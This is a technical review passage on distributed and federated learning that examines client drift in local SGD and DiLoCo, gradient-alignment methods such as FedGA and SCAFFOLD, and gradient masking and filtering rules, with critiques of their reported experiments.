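Eight DiLoCo workers training a language model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Data-parallel training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and used 500 times as much communication. Taking the same total number of steps on a single worker gave 14.72 but took eight times as long.

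### Client drift

During its local steps, each client moves towards the parameters that suit its own data. This movement, called client drift, can change both the speed of training and the solution it reaches.

The one-parameter example from the earlier sections has losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$. If we multiply the second loss by nine, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2.8$. With a learning rate of 0.1, local SGD reaches 2.8 if $K = 1$, but 2.21 if $K = 10$. As $K$ grows, the result approaches 2, halfway between the two clients' optima.

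*What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Kumar Kshitij Patel, 2025) derives the general formula for quadratic losses. In one dimension, local SGD converges to a weighted average of the clients' optima, in which a client with curvature $h$ has weight $1-(1-\alpha h)^K$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the number of local steps. The optimum of the pooled loss weights each client by $h$ instead. With many local steps, all the weights in local SGD are close to 1, so a client with an unusually sharp loss no longer has extra influence. If all clients have the same curvature, drift does not change the solution.

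Patel interprets this as a bias towards consensus, and suggests that it may help generalisation when a few clients have extreme losses, for instance because of overfitting or adversarial data. That is plausible for outliers, but the average of the clients' solutions need not be invariant. Suppose that in the regression from the first section, one client has $\beta = 10$ and the other 20. A client that trains alone puts almost no weight on the cause $X_1$, because the shortcut $X_2$ predicts the target almost perfectly. The average of the two separate solutions is about $0.006X_1 + 0.074X_2$, while pooled ERM gives $0.18X_1 + 0.05X_2$. At $\beta = -200$, the averaged model has a mean squared error of about 505, compared with 277 for ERM and 1 for $X_1$ alone. Very long local training therefore increases reliance on the shortcut here, and also raises the average training error from 0.18 to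 0.31.

A separate line of theory asks when local steps save communication. The comparison is with mini-batch SGD, in which each worker spends its $K$ gradients per round on one accurate step rather than $K$ small ones. For convex losses with little gradient noise, the error of mini-batch SGD after $R$ rounds is of the order of $LB^2/R$ at worst, however large $K$ is. Here $L$ is the largest curvature and $B$ limits the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, proved that the error of local SGD is at most of the order of

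$$\frac{LB^2}{KR} + \frac{\tau B^2}{\sqrt{R}} + \frac{\zeta B}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\tau$ limits how much the clients' Hessians differ and $\zeta$ measures how much their gradients differ at the optimum. If both are zero, 100 local steps per round can reduce the number of rounds a hundredfold. Otherwise, ignoring constants, the second term is smaller than the error of mini-batch SGD only if $\tau$ is below $L/\sqrt{R}$, which for 100 rounds is a tenth of the largest curvature. Their lower bound shows that the dependence on $\tau$ is nearly unavoidable.

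Fishr and the inconsistency score also use similar curvature across sources as a criterion. In this theory, though, similar curvature speeds up optimisation of the pooled loss, which is the objective that leads ERM to learn shortcuts.

### Parallel and sequential steps

Fish, the gradient-matching algorithm, has an outer update of the same form as local SGD's, but it trains its copy of the model on several sources in turn, whereas each local SGD worker trains only on its own source.

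To see the effect, let two sources have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the starting point. A worker that takes two steps on source 1 computes its second gradient after moving by $-\alpha g_1$, where the gradient is about $g_1 - \alpha H_1 g_1$. Its total movement is therefore $-2\alpha g_1 + \alpha^2 H_1 g_1$. Another worker does the same on source 2. Averaging the two gives

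$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(H_1g_1 + H_2g_2)$$

If instead one model takes a step on each source, as in Fish, the average over both orders is

$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(H_2g_1 + H_1g_2)$$

The sequential and parallel versions have the same first-order part. The second-order part of the sequential version raises the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$. In the parallel version, each Hessian multiplies only the gradient of its own source, so the second-order part does not promote agreement between the two gradients.

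Local SGD in fact does slightly worse than nothing. A neutral baseline is two data-parallel steps, both on the average gradient, whose second-order part is $\frac{\alpha^2}{4}(H_1+H_2)(g_1+g_2)$. Subtracting this baseline leaves

$$\text{parallel: } +\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2, \qquad \text{sequential: } -\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

So sequential steps move the parameters to where the gradients are more alike, and parallel steps move them by the same amount to where the gradients differ more.

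The one-parameter example shows both effects. With the steeper second loss, the two gradients are equal at $\theta = 3.25$. At a learning rate of 0.1, data-parallel training converges to 2.80, sequential steps to 2.88 and two parallel steps per round to 2.68. (The example also shows that agreement has no value by itself. At 3.25 the gradients agree only because both sources would prefer a smaller $\theta$.)

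Whether local steps align gradients across sources depends on which data each worker sees. If a worker has data from several sources and draws each batch from only one of them, its local steps are sequential steps across sources, which align the sources' gradients. An operator who can move data between machines could arrange this, but shuffling the data first would undo it, as it did for Fish on the coloured shapes. Private data can't be moved between machines, so the alignment has to come from somewhere else.

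### A displacement that restores agreement

Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, proved that local SGD aligns gradients only between batches of the same client. They then designed a method that adds alignment between clients. One round of federated gradient alignment (FedGA) works as follows:

1. Every participating client $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ of its loss at the shared parameters $\theta$ and sends it to the server.
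2. The server returns the average, $\bar g$.
3. Client $i$ starts from a displaced point, $\theta + \beta(g_i - \bar g)$.
4. From there, it takes $K$ ordinary local steps.
5. The server averages the clients' parameters.

Nobody has to undo the displacements, because they add up to zero over the clients. Their only lasting effect is on the gradients. At the displaced point, client $i$'s gradient has changed by about $\beta H_i(g_i - \bar g)$, and the average of these changes is $\beta\nabla r$, where

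$$r = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g_i - \bar g\|^2$$

This is half the variance that Koyama and Yamaguchi penalise, and FedGA obtains its gradient without computing second derivatives. Over a round, FedGA's expected update differs from FedAvg's by about $-\alpha\beta K\nabla r$. For two clients, two local steps and $\beta = \alpha$, adding this difference to the parallel formula above gives exactly the sequential one.

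The method requires an extra exchange between clients and server in every round, which doubles the number of communication rounds. The version with $K = 1$, called GradAlign, is meant for data centres. On small colour photographs, it reached higher test accuracy than ordinary large-batch training, with fewer updates.

Dandi and colleagues also found alignment in an existing method, SCAFFOLD, which counters drift by adding $\bar g - g_i$ to every local gradient. Compared with FedAvg, one round of SCAFFOLD moves the parameters by an additional

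$$-\frac{\alpha^2K(K-1)}{2}\nabla r$$

They call this an implicit regulariser that aligns the clients, but that description depends on the baseline. By the same kind of expansion, FedAvg differs from $K$ data-parallel steps by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two differences cancel. SCAFFOLD removes the disagreement that local steps introduce and, to this order, does not favour agreement any more than data-parallel training does.

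FedGA can favour agreement more than data-parallel training does, because the user chooses $\beta$. This happens when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha(K-1)/2$, which is 0.9 for a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $K = 10$ local steps.

### Results with one class per client

The main test used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 47 classes, with 47 clients that held 2,400 images each. Ten clients took part in each round. In one version, Dandi and colleagues divided the images at random. In the other, each client had all the training images of a single class. They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and a random split. FedProx, included for comparison, penalises clients for moving far from the shared parameters. The figures are test accuracies:

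| Method | EMNIST, random split | EMNIST, one class per client | CIFAR-10, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGA | 88.66% | 85.95% | 74.34% |
| SCAFFOLD | 88.56% | 84.67% | 73.89% |
| FedProx | 88.18% | 83.20% | 73.93% |
| FedAvg | 88.32% | 82.90% | 73.10% |

With one class per client, FedGA beats FedAvg by three points, well above the run-to-run variation of about 0.6. With random splits, it leads by 0.3 and 1.2 points. In the one-class setting, FedGA fitted the training data less closely than FedAvg but was more accurate on the test images, which suggests a regularising effect and not just faster optimisation.

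It is less clear that agreement between clients produced the gain. The best values of $\beta$ were between 1.5 and 2.5 with random splits, well above 0.9, but only 0.025 to 0.05 with one class per client. The lowest learning rate in the search was 0.05, so with ten or more local steps, $\beta$ would have had to exceed 0.225 to favour agreement more than data-parallel training does. Unless the best runs with one class per client took a single local step, FedGA offset only part of their drift. The expansion is rough at such step sizes, but measurements during training are consistent with this: the distance between a client's gradient and the average was lower under FedGA than under FedAvg, and SCAFFOLD lowered it too.

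FedGA showed no clear advantage in two further experiments. On CIFAR-100, with two classes per client, FedGA reached 24.1% and FedAvg 23.6%, a difference within the variation between runs, while SCAFFOLD failed to learn. On predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, FedGA had no advantage at any $\beta$. The clients' gradients were already very similar, which Dandi and colleagues attribute to the roles' shared spelling and vocabulary.

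None of these experiments tests out-of-distribution generalisation, because the test images came from the same distribution as the clients' combined training data. The networks were also small, and giving each client a single class is a poor model of different data sources. As with the division of Colored MNIST by label, no feature predicts the same average label in every environment, so the clients' gradients disagree about the shape of a letter as much as about any shortcut. A test of invariance would need training clients that share the same classes but have different shortcuts, and a new client for testing.

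### Random and clustered data in DiLoCo

Douillard and colleagues did compare similar and dissimilar sources, at a larger scale. They divided C4, a large collection of web text, among the workers either at random or by clustering. For the clusters, they grouped texts by the features that a pretrained model computed from them, so each worker received texts of a similar kind. The table gives the final perplexity on held-out C4 text:

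| Division of the data | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers | 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shards | 15.23 | 15.08 | 15.02 | 14.95 |
| Clustered shards | 15.18 | 15.02 | 14.91 | 14.96 |

Clustering slowed learning early on but made almost no difference at the end. Two design choices made the task easier for clustered workers. All of them started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps on the undivided data, although in a separate test, starting from scratch raised perplexity by only 0.1. The server also weighted each pseudo-gradient by the size of its cluster, which brings the average closer to the pooled objective. The held-out text came from the same mixture as the training text, and no worker's kind of text was excluded from training to serve as a test. The table therefore measures how closely DiLoCo matches pooled training, including any shortcuts that pooled training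 learns.

Douillard and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity of the workers' pseudo-gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was much higher with random shards than with clustered ones, and it fell when the number of clusters rose from four to eight. It increased towards the end of training with random shards. With clustered shards, only its spread increased, and the researchers suspect that each worker was settling into a different low region of the loss.

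More surprisingly, pseudo-gradients grew more similar as the number of local steps increased, even though drift had more time to act. Douillard and colleagues suggest that longer local training averages out the noise of single batches, which makes the common direction clearer. If that is right, pseudo-gradients are better for measuring agreement than single-batch gradients.

The length of the clustered workers' averaged pseudo-gradient was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, as it would be if their pseudo-gradients were perpendicular and equally long. This also indicates that the workers agreed little. With eight workers, the average would then be 35% as long as a single pseudo-gradient, compared with 75% if each pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5.

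Averaging perpendicular updates is similar to the example of the two chess books, where averaging the gradients taught the network both shortcuts. DiLoCo's average likewise keeps a fraction of what every worker learned alone. The outer momentum then amplifies whatever recurs from round to round, whether it comes from all workers or from one, up to seven times the size of one averaged pseudo-gradient. This need not be a fault in a language model, because texts about medicine and football require different facts and the model should learn both.

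Perplexity may also fail to reflect differences that appear later. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model of about 550 million parameters with DiLoCo, using eight workers and 100 local steps, then fine-tuned it for dialogue. After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, against 0.207 for data-parallel training. After fine-tuning, it answered 24.7% of MMLU questions correctly, against 33.0% for the data-parallel model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Switching to data-parallel training after pretraining did not help.

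Acker and colleagues attribute this result to "representation drift", in which the workers' internal features diverge until their average is incoherent. But they did not measure the features, and the DiLoCo model also had a clearly higher pretraining loss, by 0.15 to 0.20, so the result is weak evidence about the cause. A data-parallel model stopped at the same loss would have shown whether drift or weaker pretraining was responsible. Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason to test more than perplexity.

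### Disagreement without different sources

Workers disagree even when their data come from a single source. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied the gap between each worker's parameters and the average. They split small image and text datasets at random among four workers, which took five local steps per round.

With random splits, gaps arise because each worker draws different batches. For a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$ and the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the gap among $M$ workers after $K$ steps is approximately

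$$\alpha^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2\sum_{q=0}^{K-1}(1-\alpha\lambda)^{2q}$$

Curvature by itself reduces the gap between workers, because a steep loss pulls them back together. With $\alpha\lambda = 0.5$ and five steps, the sum is 1.33, compared with 5 in a flat direction. But the gaps are larger in sharp directions if the noise there is sufficiently stronger, and earlier measurements indicate that noise variance grows at least in proportion to curvature.

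The experiments support this. Dimlioglu and colleagues collected the gaps from recent rounds and compared the directions they span with the sharpest directions of the loss, taking as many sharp directions as there were classes. For all three networks tested, the gaps captured a substantial part of the gradient's component in those sharp directions. This is useful because the gaps require no extra computation, whereas finding the sharp directions from the Hessian requires a lot.

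In the same networks, more of the gradient lay in the sharp directions as training went on, but those directions contributed little to progress. Training stalled when the researchers kept only the part of each round's update that lay in the sharp directions, and continued almost as before when they removed that part.

These were small networks trained on 5,000 examples, but the result makes it harder to treat disagreement between workers as a sign of a shortcut. All the data came from one source, so no feature could have been specific to a source, yet the workers still disagreed in a systematic pattern. With real clients, the same noise would add to the disagreement caused by differences in their data. To distinguish the two, a server that sees only the updates would need a baseline, such as the disagreement between updates from two halves of one client's data.

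## Filtering and masking updates from clients and workers

Parallel local steps do not encourage agreement between sources, so several groups have changed the averaging step. The clients train as before, but the server discards, shrinks or reweights the parts of their updates that conflict.

Tenison, Francis and Rish (2021), in *Gradient-Masked Federated Optimization*, started with the hard AND-mask. Their server averages the clients' parameters as FedAvg does, then takes an extra step along the clients' masked gradients. They set the threshold to 0.8 and describe this as agreement among 80% of clients, although their formula requires 90%. On Colored MNIST, the method was more accurate than FedAvg on images with reversed colours, but the paper shows the results only as plots. Because the server still applies the ordinary average, any shortcuts in that average still enter the model. The paper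 also doesn't test a version with an unmasked extra step, so faster progress per round could explain some of the gain.

### A softer mask

Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, apply the mask to the average update itself. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change that client $i$ makes to the parameters during its local steps. The agreement of $N$ clients on parameter $j$ is

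$$A_j = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{i,j})\right|$$

If $A_j$ is at least $\tau$, the server applies the average update for that parameter unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies the update by $A_j$. The researchers used $\tau = 0.4$, which gives the following multipliers for ten clients:

| Split of the signs | Agreement | Multiplier | Probability if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|
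| 7–3 or clearer | 0.4 to 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 5–5 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

This is a weak filter, since a third of random components pass unchanged. It shrinks the dead zones of the AND-mask but does not remove them, because an even split still blocks the update. With only two clients, the agreement is either 0 or 1, so the soft mask is identical to the hard one.

The mask was softened to speed up training. On handwritten digits, with each client holding only some of the classes, the hard mask reached about the same accuracy as the soft one but needed more communication rounds.

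### Familiar data and new data

Most of the paper's experiments test the model on the same distribution as the clients' combined training data. They cover five image datasets and 10 to 500 clients, ten of which take part in each round. When each client had only a few classes, adding the mask to FedAvg raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, from 51.7% to 53.8%. When the data was split randomly among clients, the average gain was about half a point. A random split gives clients no shortcuts of their own, so part of the benefit must have another cause, such as less noise or tuning an extra setting.

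The out-of-distribution test used coloured digits. Each client had its own link between colours and digits, and the test images had a link that no client had seen. These are the test accuracies with FedAvg:

| Clients | Differences between clients | Plain averaging | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Colours | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| 100 | Colours | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| 500 | Colours | 89.0% | 90.1% |
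| 10 | Colours and classes | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| 100 | Colours and classes | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| 500 | Colours and classes | 84.5% | 86.2% |

The mask also helped with three other federated algorithms, and it did better in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 3.6 points. But the colour shortcut was not much of an obstacle here, because every client had a different colour code and no single colour rule worked for all of them. Plain averaging already reached 84% to 90%, whereas ERM got 17% on the reversed colours of the original Colored MNIST. The gain was about twice as large when the clients also differed in their classes, so the mask seems to help with missing classes at least as much as with misleading colours.

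A more realistic experiment used handwriting from 3,000 clients, each with its own writers, and tested the model on new writers. With 30 clients per round, the mask raised FedAvg's accuracy from 94.3% to 95.6%. With ten per round, it lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 96.2%, the best result of any method on this dataset, to 95.6%. All these figures are the best test accuracy reached during training, so the choice of model depended partly on the test data.

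Tenison and colleagues also tested masking in a single training round on images of clothing, with two of ten clients taking part. Masking lowered accuracy on those two clients' data from 89.6% to 86.7% and raised it on the other eight clients' data from 71.6% to 75.8%. The mask may have done this by removing whatever only one client had learned. But masking also makes the update smaller, which could have the same effect by keeping the model closer to its starting point. A comparison with the plain average, shrunk to the same length, would have separated the two explanations.

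### Accepting or rejecting whole gradients

Gradient agreement filtering compares complete gradients instead of single components. Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, designed it for data-parallel training. It uses the cosine distance, which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Each training step works as follows:

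1. Start a running sum with the gradient of one randomly chosen worker.
2. Take the other workers in turn and compute the cosine distance between each gradient and the running sum.
3. Add the gradient to the sum if the distance is at most $\tau$.
4. Divide the sum by the number of gradients in it and update the model. If the sum still contains only one gradient, skip the update.

In the main experiment, two GPUs trained an image network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each GPU computed its gradient on 100 images, one from each class. The researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on validation images:

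| Wrong labels | Filtering | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 62% |
| 15% | 60% | 53% |
| 30% | 54% | 40% |
| 50% | 48% | 33% |
| 60% | 39% | 20% |
| 75% | 13% | 11% |

The gains are large, though the paper is inconsistent about the largest, giving it as 18.2, 18.4 and 19 points in different places. The method also helped with real labelling errors. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which a human annotator had mislabelled 40% of the images, it reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for averaging. The network trained by averaging had memorised all its training labels, while the filtered one matched only 59.6% of them.

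This experiment tests resistance to noise rather than to shift between sources. Both batches came from the same dataset, with the same mix of classes and the same rate of wrong labels, so their gradients could differ only because of which images and errors happened to fall in each batch. With two workers, the method either averages both gradients or skips the step, so it cannot drop one worker and keep the other. When some labels were wrong, the best threshold was 0.97, which accepts any two gradients less than about 88° apart.

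A filter on whole gradients would also struggle with real shortcuts. Suppose two sources have gradients (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the first two components are shortcuts and the third is a shared pattern. Their cosine distance is 0.5, so the filter accepts both, and the average contains both shortcuts. The AND-mask at full agreement would keep only the third component. If the sources share no pattern, the filter rejects every gradient. This could easily happen in DiLoCo, where workers with clustered text produced nearly perpendicular pseudo-gradients.

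The result also depends on the order of the workers. If nine of ten gradients agree and the tenth is perpendicular to them, the method has a one-in-ten chance of starting with the tenth and wasting the whole step. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trying every worker's gradient as the starting point, but leave that to future work.

### Alignment at both the client and the server

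*Federated Unsupervised Domain Generalization Using Global and Local Alignment of Gradients* (Pourpanah, Molahasani and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called FedGaLA. Each client has unlabelled images in one style and learns features by recognising altered copies of the same image.

During local training, the client compares each layer's batch gradient with the latest change in that layer of the global model, and skips the layer's update if the cosine similarity is not positive. The server then gives client $i$ the weight $(\cos_i + 1)/2$, where $\cos_i$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the average update. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, computes a new average, and repeats this three times. The server keeps every update because discarding one would remove a whole client.

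The server's rule only mildly reduces the share of a client whose update differs from the others. For example, if two of three clients send the same update and the third sends a perpendicular one of equal length, the third client's share falls from 33% to about 26%.

The printed client rule appears to have the wrong sign. Training moves against the gradient, so a gradient that points the same way as the last global change would undo that change. This may just be a notation error. However, clients discarded about 68% of their layer gradients early in training and 37% by round 100, while random directions would give 50%. The high early rate would be surprising if the rule kept steps that continue the global model's progress, although overshooting could also explain it.

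To test the features on a new style, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 10% of that style's images, with labels, which makes the task easier than domain generalisation. The baseline below is the same method without any alignment:

| Dataset | Without alignment | FedGaLA |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 58.6% | 60.0% |
| DomainNet (20 classes) | 39.5% | 41.1% |
| Office-Home | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 55.1% | 56.7% |

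FedGaLA's gains are consistent but small. On PACS, the federated baseline without alignment scored 58.6%, client alignment alone 58.8% and server alignment alone 58.5%, so neither had a clear effect without the other. The paper reports a much larger gain over methods trained on pooled data, for example 60.0% against 41.6% on PACS. Alignment cannot explain most of this gap, because the federated baseline was already far ahead of those methods.

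Pourpanah and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, in a one-layer network, the covariance between two clients' gradients falls as their inputs become less similar. Gradient agreement therefore measures how similar the images are, but it does not show whether the clients agree on an invariant feature or a shared shortcut.

### How plain averaging fares

Early tests of federated domain generalisation usually had one client per environment. In *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023) introduced a way to divide any set of environments among any number of clients, with a setting $\lambda$ that controls the mixture. At $\lambda = 1$, all clients have the same mix of environments. At $\lambda = 0$, no two clients share an environment, unless there are more clients than environments, in which case each client has data from only one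 environment.

The benchmark covers 14 methods on seven datasets, including methods adapted from ordinary domain generalisation and methods built for clients with different data. Its results show that large performance gaps remain, especially with many clients, very different clients or realistic datasets. Zhu and colleagues cite it among the evidence that ERM on pooled data is hard to beat.

Two later papers each rank their own method first, so neither settles whether specialised methods reliably improve on averaging. *FedAlign* (2025) reports that many specialised methods are unstable across datasets and sometimes do worse than FedAvg. Its baselines also lost accuracy as the number of clients grew. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* reports that two versions of its method ranked above the federated baselines.

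The benchmark's way of dividing data also exposes a problem for masks. Suppose one environment has 7,000 images and three others have 1,000 each. With ten clients and $\lambda = 0$, the large environment gets seven clients and the others get one each. If the large environment disagrees with the other three about the sign of a parameter's update, the clients split 7–3, and gradient-masked averaging applies the update at full strength in the direction favoured by only one of the four environments. To measure agreement between environments, a mask has to count environments rather than clients, but the server may not know which clients share an environment.

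### Late updates in language-model training

In DiLoCo, fast workers have to wait for slow ones at every synchronisation. Asynchronous versions apply each pseudo-gradient as soon as it arrives, but by then the global model has changed, so the pseudo-gradient of a slow worker is out of date. Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, correct such updates by comparing them with the outer momentum, the running average of recent updates. They do this separately for each block of parameters, such as one weight matrix:

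| Cosine similarity with the momentum | Correction |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | None |
| From 0 to 0.2 | Rotate the block towards the momentum and keep its length |
| Below 0 | Shrink the part that opposes the momentum |

Workers also start from a prediction of where the momentum will take the global model.

With the published settings, the correction is uneven. If a block has the same length as the momentum, the method rotates it by about 18° when it is perpendicular to the momentum, but shortens it by only an eighth when it points in exactly the opposite direction. A block with a similarity of −0.01 to the momentum stays almost unchanged, while one with 0.01 gets nearly the full rotation. Pseudo-gradients from different data sources may be close to perpendicular, in which case the method would turn a rare source's update towards the direction of earlier updates from more active workers.

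The main test had five workers, each with text in one language. The English worker was the fastest and made 58.2% of the updates, while the two slowest made 12% together. HeLoCo's final loss was 7.91, compared with 7.96 for the best earlier asynchronous method. In longer runs with 13 combinations of worker speeds, it beat that method in 12, by at most 3.3%. It beat synchronous DiLoCo in only four of the 13 when both trained on the same amount of text, but in 12 when both trained for the same time.

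These models had only 15 million parameters and had hardly begun to learn. Even the lowest loss, 6.50, corresponds to a perplexity of about 665. Al Asif and colleagues list the small scale as a limitation.

The nanochat experiment of Acker and colleagues used a larger model, but the pretraining text was shuffled, so it did not test different sources. After fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored 24.0% on easy school science questions and 24.3% on harder ones, compared with 43.6% and 32.0% for data-parallel training. The DiLoCo model performed at chance on both, as it did on MMLU, which suggests that it may not have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. If so, these scores would be a poor measure of the knowledge it had acquired.

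None of these language-model experiments tests on a held-out source. *HeLoCo* tests on the same five languages it trains on, and the DiLoCo runs with clustered text use a test set from the same mixture as the training data. They therefore provide no evidence that filtering updates helps a language model on a new source. A direct test would leave one language or type of website out of training, choose all settings without it, and then compare filtered and plain averaging on it with equal computation.

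### Getting signs out of a sum

In a data centre, workers usually combine gradients by all-reduce, which gives every worker the sum. In the common ring version, each worker adds its gradient to a partial sum and passes the result on, so no worker holds all the separate gradients. Computing a mask requires the number of gradients that were positive, which cannot be recovered from the sum.

The AND-mask and its soft version need only two sums, one of the gradients and one of their signs. An 8-bit integer can hold the sum of up to 127 signs, so a second all-reduce for the signs would add about 25% to the traffic of 32-bit gradients. Gradient agreement filtering is harder to adapt because each decision depends on the gradients accepted before it.

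Measurements of a related method suggest that a second pass adds little time. Choukroun, Azoulay and Kisilev (2024), in *Adaptive Consensus Gradients Aggregation for Scaled Distributed Training*, weight each worker's gradient by its agreement with the average, which takes two full all-reduces per step. With up to 32 GPUs, steps took 4% to 5% longer than with plain averaging. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to about 76%, though again the workers' data sources did not differ. In pretraining the language model BERT, the workers' gradients were so similar that the method weighted them almost equally, much as plain averaging does.

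In federated learning, the server normally receives each client's update separately and can count the signs itself. It cannot do this under privacy protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates.

### Many workers and weak signals

When a shared pattern is noisy, a mask that requires full agreement discards most updates to it even with ten environments, and practically all of them with 64 workers.

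Requiring a fixed share of matching signs is less extreme, but it still discards weak signals. Suppose each worker's gradient for some parameter is a common signal plus random noise ten times as large. Each worker's gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 workers reduces the noise to about a third of the signal, so the average is quite reliable. But the expected agreement is only 0.08, so gradient-masked averaging would cut the update to about 8% of its size, even though every worker shares the signal.

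Masking pseudo-gradients instead of single-batch gradients helps with this. If the signal stays constant over 100 local steps, the noise in a worker's total update is as large as the signal. The update then has the right sign 84% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.68, well above the threshold of 0.4. Averaging the updates of all workers from the same source before comparing signs would reduce the noise further and give each source one vote.

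The convergence theorem of Tenison and colleagues shows how costly strict masks can be. If every parameter passes the mask with probability at least $\alpha$, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2 T}$$

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of rounds needed for the same bound by 100. The proof assumes that the mask is random and independent of the gradients, so it does not cover the selection that a mask is meant to perform. The paper calls the result a sanity check.

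### Optimisers that undo the mask

Adam divides each gradient component by the square root of a running average of its squared values, so any constant multiplier from a soft mask cancels out.

Hard masks lose some of their effect too. Suppose a component always has the same sign and size but passes the mask in only 1% of steps. Without Adam, it would move at 1% of its normal speed. Adam's average gradient also falls to 1%, but its divisor falls to 10%, so the component moves at about 10% of its normal speed. In general, a component with a pass rate of $p$ moves at about $\sqrt{p}$ times its normal speed. Applying the mask after Adam's rescaling avoids the problem, if nothing later rescales the update.

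Gradient clipping, which limits the length of a gradient, can also interfere with rules that reweight workers. Choukroun and colleagues found that clipping seemed to reduce their method's advantage on a large image network, although such networks need it to train well.

### What only one source teaches

The most serious objection to masks is that they can remove knowledge along with shortcuts. Suppose a word appears in the text of only one client out of ten. The parameters that represent the word as an input have a gradient of zero for the other nine clients. Plain averaging therefore keeps a tenth of the client's update. Gradient-masked averaging multiplies that by the agreement, which is also a tenth, and so keeps a hundredth. The AND-mask keeps nothing.

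A scanner artefact that appears in only one hospital would produce the same pattern of gradients as a useful word that appears in only one client's data, so the server cannot distinguish them from the signs alone. Discarding both may be reasonable for an image classifier that has to work in a new hospital, but a language model is supposed to know what its rare sources contain.

Average scores can hide this loss. Zhu and colleagues proved that ignoring the source raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most the share of examples whose best prediction changes when the source is unknown. If all of these examples come from a source that supplies 2% of the data, the average error rises by at most two percentage points, even if the model becomes useless for that source.

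*HeLoCo* reports a case in which an average hid worsening performance on one language. When one worker was slow, the model fell behind on that worker's language. With four slow workers, or three very slow ones, the loss on the fast worker's language began to rise again while the others improved, and the mean loss over all five languages stayed fairly stable. Letting each worker switch to the language with the least training so far made the results more even. Workers cannot switch in this way when the data are private and have to stay with one client.
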